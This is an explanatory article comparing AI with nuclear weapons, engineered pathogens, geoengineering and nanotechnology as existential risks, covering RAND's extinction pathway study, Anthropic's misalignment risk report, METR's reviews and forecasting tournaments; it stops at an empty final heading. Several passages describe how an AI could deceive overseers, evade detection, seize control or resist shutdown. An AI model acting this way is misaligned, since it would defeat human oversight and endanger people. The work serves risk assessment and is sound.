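# AI compared with other technologies as an existential risk: control, reversibility and near-term benefits

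## Existential risk and the technologies said to pose it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions can pose such risks, but most of the debate is about human technologies: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, deliberate changes to the climate, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence (AI). *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the idea that self-improving machines might wipe out humanity to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler, and the idea that atomic weapons might do so to H. G. Wells. Scientists took up these concerns after the Second World War, when some who had worked on the atomic bomb began to campaign for its control.

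### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first systematic account in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly each member of the group fares. Bostrom called a risk endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. Examples of terminal harm are a life sentence for one person and genocide for a people. A risk is existential when it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom judged that a nuclear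 exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe. A collapse of civilisation also qualifies if the survivors can never rebuild. One reason they might fail, according to Bostrom, is that earlier generations have already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore that a primitive society would need to recover. Surviving technical records would help such a society. The definition also covers a permanent loss of control over the future, in which people may survive under a power they cannot remove, with aims that are bad or badly mistaken. Bostrom's examples were a stable world tyranny and a flawed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans that pursues goals its makers never meant to give it.

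These last cases rest on a judgement about value. Bostrom conceded that judging which futures are too narrow requires knowing which are desirable, and he measured the loss against a "posthuman" society of greatly enhanced beings. A reader who doesn't want such a society can reject that standard and still agree that extinction would be a disaster.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation but allows recovery. Researchers have not settled how large the share must be. In a review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Survivors of a catastrophe can study what went wrong and prepare for the next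 one. Bostrom's main practical point was that existential risks allow no such trial and error, so people must judge them without a past case to learn from.

Public debate about AI often blurs these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who quote odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two experts can therefore give the same odds but expect different events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" only for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a loss is existential only if it is permanent. If people did regain control, even at enormous cost, the episode would be at most a global catastrophe.

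As Bostrom uses the term, a technology can pose an existential risk even if it later proves harmless. He counted the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first human-made existential risk because some of the bomb's builders had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and nobody could then rule that out entirely. Physicists now know that it could not have happened, but people have to act on what they know at the time. For the same reason, the list includes machines that nobody has built yet.

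### The technologies on the list

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones. States keep them to deter attack and, if deterrence fails, to destroy armies and cities. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, puts the first atomic bombs at a thousand times the destructive power of earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs at a thousand times more again. People have feared extinction from nuclear war for two reasons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that radioactive fallout from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and others shifted attention to "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the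 world. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the world's arsenals had shrunk from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 by 2023, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other disease agent whose genes someone has altered or written from scratch. The techniques serve medicine and basic research, and several leading states have also run biological weapons programmes. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease becomes, but the Oxford brief warned that a designer could combine high lethality, easy transmission and a long incubation period, which occur separately in nature. Bostrom cited an accident in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests, produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work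 in the open literature. A newer concern is "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards them, because such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. The more familiar of its two forms would cool the planet by spreading sulphate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Supporters see this as a last resort against global warming. It is on the Oxford list because a single country could do it alone and because its side effects, which might include drought, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, are poorly understood. The brief singled out synthetic biology and general AI as threats to human survival, so sunlight reflection was discussed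 mainly as a possible global catastrophe.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his team looked for ways a hostile AI might exterminate humanity. One was deliberate warming, which he described in 2025 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team judged that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave no part of the Earth fit for humans.

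Self-replicating nanotechnology remains hypothetical. Molecular nanotechnology would build things with atomic precision, which could make manufacturing cheaper and medicine better. The dangerous version would be a robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and copies itself. Bostrom thought a malicious person could destroy the biosphere with such robots, and in 2002 he ranked their deliberate misuse as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, ahead of nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens. The ranking was a guess he offered as a basis for discussion. An accidental release, the "grey goo" of popular accounts, worried him less because engineers could make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. The Oxford brief of 2014 stressed the more ordinary danger that home fabricators would let people make weapons beyond the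 reach of arms control.

Finally, AI is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence, with uses from writing software to medical research. To show how it could go wrong, Bostrom described a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to catastrophe in the current literature: people use AI to wage more destructive war, AI speeds up other dangerous sciences such as biology, or people lose control of a system that can out-plan them. The first two involve other technologies on the list, so AI can increase the risks from those technologies as well as posing its own.

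People disagree sharply about the third route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who think the grand claims for AI are a mirage, people who see AI as a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and people who expect it to become an autonomous power. The first two groups also expect harm, but from the people and institutions that use AI.

### How AI models are stored and run

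A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in many layers, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit influences the next. During training, a program shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so no one sets them by hand. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips are housed in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

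Training an AI model produces a file of weights. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. Copies of the model can run in several data centres at once, and switching off one server does not affect the copies on the others.

Control over a model therefore depends on who holds the file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to its servers over the internet. The company can cut off a customer, correct a fault for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that such a release is irreversible. A website can delete its own copy but not the copies on private computers, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer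 of a closed model could also lose control of the weights if someone stole them.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. Software around the model gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task ends or something interrupts it. An agent therefore makes most of the decisions about how to act on the model's output, which a chatbot that only answers questions leaves to the user.

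As of late 2026, the leading AI systems write software, analyse large bodies of data and help scientists find new medicines. They also increasingly act on their own, according to *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), written for the United Nations' news service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that the length of time agents can work without help had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

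### The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a worldwide priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

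The statement ranks AI risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't explain how the risks compare. Its signatories did not have to agree on how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or what AI has in common with a virus or a warhead. The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk rather than its priority. Pandemics and nuclear war are also awkward benchmarks for extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that nuclear war would directly end the species, and very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main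 cause of extinction. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously in 2023, but only weak evidence of how AI compares with other risks.

### Control, distribution and reversibility

A proper comparison requires properties that one can check for each technology. Three such properties directly affect whether people could stop a technology that had become dangerous.

The locus of control is the person, organisation or system whose decision starts, directs or stops a technology at a given moment. Control can pass from one holder to another while the technology is running. Beard and Bronson observe that a few decision-makers hold the world's nuclear weapons, while everyone takes part in climate change, though very unequally.

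Distribution is how many separate places, owners or copies a technology has. The Future of Humanity Institute contrasted nuclear weapons, which need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, with newer technologies that need no such rare and controllable material and could spread to small states or terrorist groups.

Reversibility is the extent to which people can stop a technology's operation, undo its effects and lose the know-how behind it. One of these may be possible when the others are not. For example, a government can quickly close a laboratory and still face an epidemic that began there, and the published method will remain after the laboratory has closed and the epidemic has ended.

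A machine that stamps metal parts in a factory shows all three properties in their simplest form. It has one operator, one site and one switch that stops it. The firm can melt down a faulty batch and start again, but stopping the machine will not heal a crushed hand or make engineers elsewhere forget how to build one. If the firm adds a timer that starts the machine at night, the locus of control moves from the operator to a program until morning, while the site and the switch stay the same. If the manufacturer sells ten thousand of the machines, each still has its own operator and switch, but stopping them all requires reaching ten thousand switches.

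## Testing whether a technology could end humanity

A technology that nobody can stop is an existential risk only if it could also end humanity or permanently ruin its future. There are no past cases to study, so many researchers use pathway analysis, which means working out step by step what would have to happen for a technology to cause extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such a chain for AI. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a harmful process. The process has serious effects in the outside world, the effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If an AI system broke into a power company's network, that would be evidence about the early steps, but not about whether scattered survivors could grow food. Blocking one essential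 step closes a route to extinction, though others may stay open.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is a pathway analysis by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explained its design in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to refute it. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, since the team might have overlooked a route to extinction.

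They examined three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would ever try.

For nuclear war, the team considered governments that give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI that deceives officials into attacking, and an AI that takes control of weapons without permission. Vermeer then considered the worst case, in which all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads are launched. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause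 extinction".

The team could not dismiss pathogens so easily. Vermeer began by calculating that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive in a world of more than 8 billion. Even a disease that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave more than 8,000, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

This sum counts everyone who survives the disease, but some of them might die soon afterwards. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, without working hospitals or a food supply. The RAND report acknowledged that so small a population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. However, the sum also assumes that everyone catches the disease, when in practice many communities would isolate themselves. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly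 everyone it reached, so these isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction. An AI would have to find them and kill them by some other means. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

Deliberate warming came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But the industrial gases that Vermeer described trap much more heat and could leave people nowhere to go, which the report called "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The physical argument is strong, but the case for AI's role is weak, because someone would have to make the gases on an enormous scale without being noticed, and the team found it unclear how AI would help.

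From the three scenarios the team drew four capabilities that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. The last may be the hardest to acquire, because today's AI depends on power stations and data centres that people run. As people died, these would stop working while the AI still had survivors to find. Even so, Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

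The RAND team found an extinction objective necessary partly because of the scenarios it chose. All three involve something like a weapon, which someone must choose to use against humanity. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligence kills everyone as a side effect of turning the solar system into a calculating device. People have similarly wiped out many species by clearing forests for farmland, with no wish to harm the animals in them. An AI that did this to humanity would not need an extinction objective, but it would need far more physical power than RAND assumed in any of its scenarios.

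### What a test of total extinction leaves out

Vermeer's team tested for total extinction because they wanted to examine the one-sentence statement of 2023, which had warned of extinction. Evidence that AI might cause a social collapse would not have tested that warning. A narrow test is also easier for outsiders to check, since they can look up the number of warheads and the area of the world's farmland. The team doubted that forecasters' odds were much use to policymakers. Working through particular scenarios led them to measures that would help even if AI proved harmless: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent warming gases and better pandemic surveillance. Vermeer opposed shutting AI down, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits.

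The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objected that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. Its more important objection was that an AI could take control long before it could kill everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of its population of 9 million. Once an AI held power, the group argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

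The Dutch figure understates what the takeover required, because Germany also had an army in the country to enforce its orders. An AI would need some equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, with outside help, so it was not a permanent loss of control. But the group is right about time. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the AI has to reach isolated communities before its own power supply fails. An AI that ruled over living people could have them maintain the power stations and would be in no hurry. A reader of the essay complained that this changed the question and asked for a concrete strategy. The complaint is a fair defence of RAND's result, which was about killing everyone directly, but it doesn't rule out the indirect route.

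Other critics think that RAND's approach misses slow damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that wear down a society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Suppose that AI-made propaganda has weakened trust in government for years, while banks, hospitals and power companies have all come to rely on the same few models. A fault then disables the models. A healthy country would recover after a very difficult month, but this one might be unable to organise a response.

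*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, made a related argument about existential risks in general. It borrowed a distinction from disaster research between a hazard and a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses make a town vulnerable, and the people who live in them are exposed. Liu and colleagues thought researchers had concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. A list of weapons that might kill everyone, such as RAND's, covers only hazards.

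These critics have shown that RAND's three scenarios are not the only ones to consider, but they still have to explain why the damage would be permanent. Societies have often collapsed, and others have replaced them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people while they can still take the decisions back. Slow damage also gives people more time to notice it, although by then they may depend on the systems that cause it. Pathway analysis can still be applied to accumulative risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for both gradual and sudden loss of control.

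### How the risks are changing

RAND had already published a broader study, which the US Congress required by law in 2022. The study had to cover both existential and global catastrophic risks. The law, as Pielke quotes it in *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's.

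In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues examined AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they asked how bad the consequences could be, how good the evidence was and whether the risk would change over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall. The other four risks appeared to be rising because of human activity, although they were too uncertain about AI to judge with any confidence how much its risk was changing.

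Their view of nuclear war seems to conflict with RAND's later report. The 2024 team wrote that severe ecological damage from such a war could cause human extinction, but a year later Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Much of the difference comes from the standard of proof. The 2024 team described the most serious consequence it could not rule out, while Vermeer's team looked for a conclusive threat. The first standard is more useful for deciding what to prepare for, and the second for judging whether extinction is likely.

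The 2024 study is also better suited to assessing the combined damage that Kasirzadeh describes. Willis and colleagues named interactions among the hazards as one of four factors behind the changes in risk, along with technological change, the maturity of global governance and failures of human development. AI was their main example of a hazard that makes others worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it might destabilise governments, economies and essential services, or disempower people.

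But the team found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling for AI. By contrast, asteroids and eruptions have left a geological record, and scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well. The team suggested ways to respond to and recover from each of the other five hazards, such as stockpiling food in case of nuclear war. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

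### Who would set off a disaster, and why

Neither RAND study gives a general reason why anyone would start down one of these paths. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and their deaths would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

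Bostrom's argument assumes a world like the present one, where states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes and no world authority can make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He describes four ways a technology could bring disaster to such a world.

One way a technology could end humanity is by making mass destruction easy for individuals. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, without uranium or plutonium. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, and different people would destroy one city after another.

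A technology could also give powerful actors an incentive to do great harm. During the Cold War, submarines that an enemy could not find helped keep the peace, because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If the submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first.

Many small harms could add up to a disaster, as with greenhouse gases. No single driver or farmer does noticeable damage. Bostrom imagines a planet several times more sensitive to those gases, where ordinary decisions would together ruin civilisation.

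Finally, a technology may carry a hidden danger, so that even careful and cooperative people go ahead with it by mistake. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a test bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the wartime one about whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

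Most of Bostrom's examples are imaginary. The real technologies fit his types roughly as follows.

| Technology | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Incentives for powerful actors | Only states have them, and fear of an enemy's attack is a reason to strike first |
| Engineered pathogens | Destruction made easy for individuals | Cheaper tools and published methods could bring a pandemic within reach of a small group |
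| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Incentives for powerful actors | A country suffering from heat could start alone, and others would bear some of the side effects |
| Self-replicating machines | Destruction made easy for individuals | One malicious person could release a machine that copies itself |
| AI | Incentives for powerful actors | Developers who see the danger may continue because their rivals will |

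AI is the hardest technology to place. Developers who race one another are in a position similar to one that Bostrom counts as a case of bad incentives. He asks what the builders of the atomic bomb would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. They might have carried on for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Hidden danger fits AI less well, because Bostrom reserves that type for disasters that would happen even if everyone coordinated. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed the 2023 statement, so they knew that many experts feared extinction. AI has features of two other types as well, since models that anyone can download might help individuals to do great harm, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk consists of many small harms. A treaty between the leading developers would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

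RAND's scenario of deliberate warming does not fit any of the four types well. It requires too much industry for individuals to carry out easily, and hardly any government would have a reason to do it. RAND's team had to assume an actor with vast resources and a wish to kill everyone, and the four types do not cover such an actor.

Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned that relying too much on governance is dangerous. That danger is real, because the remedies Bostrom discusses include constant surveillance of everyone, and he himself listed permanent world tyranny as an example of an existential catastrophe.

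### From imagined systems to existing ones

RAND's team asked what a hypothetical AI would need to end humanity, and AI companies now ask a similar question about models they have already built. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* that includes a long argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, that the misalignment it knows of is unlikely to do much harm, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it were wrong. In this argument, as in RAND's list, a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong.

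METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers saw examples missing from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

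An argument that AI is safe because its capabilities are limited applies to the models that exist at the time, and has to be made again for their successors. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) described Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low but not negligible, a case Anthropic also meant to cover some future models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

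*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and would reach some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Most of these are software tasks, and a model that can work for weeks is not necessarily able to deceive its overseers. But a long covert operation would require long and reliable work, so the trend removes one of the obstacles to such an operation.

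It may also be hard to tell when the argument has stopped working. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research can no longer show further progress because the models score too high. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier "very low" rating for this danger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also lists limitations of its case on misalignment, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow larger.

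This problem affects RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons less, because that verdict rests on the number of warheads and the area of farmland, which are measurable and change slowly. An AI that killed everyone would have to survive without human maintainers. That requires capable robots and an industry to supply them, so this barrier may remain for some time after the others have gone. Loss of control requires less. According to Axios, today's systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these requires the ability to repair a power station, so the argument from limited capabilities will probably fail for loss of control well before it fails for extinction.

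## Probability estimates for each technology

Pathway analysis does not show how likely extinction is, so several researchers have tried to compare the technologies on one scale by estimating a probability for each. These estimates are all judgements, and how much weight they deserve depends on who made them, how carefully, and whether people with different backgrounds reach similar answers.

### Ord's estimates of 2020

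The best-known estimates are the personal ones that the philosopher Toby Ord published in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI with aims that conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, with AI and engineered pandemics making up about four-fifths of it. Like Bostrom, Ord counted a permanent loss of control, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

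Ord asked readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they were meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

Ord returned to the subject in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said which risks had risen or fallen but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones to roughly the nearest factor of ten and thought none had moved that far. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst path that scientists had considered, partly because people had acted to reduce them. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from between 1.5 and 4.5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C, which indicated that the risk had been smaller all along.

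He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. His 2020 estimate was low partly because scientists knew of no way for all-out war with the existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

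Ord saw both good and bad signs for pandemics and AI. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, but AI might help more people make dangerous pathogens. He worried about competition between the largest technology companies but was encouraged by the new attention from governments. He also took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, but developers have since built agents out of them, which makes this much less reassuring.

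### The forecasting tournament of 2022

One person's estimates are weak evidence of what other informed people would conclude. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were experts, some on a particular technology and others on existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics.

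Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, where they debated, revised their numbers and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning, but accuracy was harder to reward because some outcomes won't be known until 2100. For questions about years after 2030, they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and earned more the closer they came.

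The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Their extinction threshold is slightly looser than RAND's.

The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's figures. The AI results come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the pathogen results from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams, and the nuclear weapons results from the Institute. The totals come from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. "Specialists" are experts on the technology in that row or, in the last row, on any of the risks. The organisers asked about the total separately, so the rows need not add up to it.

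| Technology | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Specialists: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

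Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, with a probability nearly twice that of AI. Dividing their extinction estimate by their catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction: about 1 in 54 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 6 for AI. Nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity, but many forecasters noted that it would probably spare remote islands and much of the southern hemisphere.

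The nuclear forecasters had some historical evidence but disagreed about how to use it. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold for one. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or tried to estimate how close each Cold War false alarm had come to war. One team reported that such choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some expected it after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause it.

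The pathogen forecasts are the least reliable of the three. The organisers feared that a debate about how to kill everyone with a disease might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. Only seven biology specialists answered the second survey. Their median probability of extinction was a hundred times that of the superforecasters, but two or three different answers could have changed their median a great deal.

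### Why the debate changed few minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of debate, with money for persuading others, would bring the groups closer together. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They thought this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation. They made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

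Some participants had simpler explanations. In comments on the Institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex subject. According to one reader's summary of the report, 51 per cent of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

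The groups also differed from the start. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to spend months discussing it. Other specialists might therefore have given lower median estimates.

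Much of the argument about AI was over how soon very capable systems would arrive, but disagreement about timing does not explain most of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI specialists. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it. The two groups must also have disagreed about what such an AI would do, or what people could do about it.

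### How the near-term forecasts turned out

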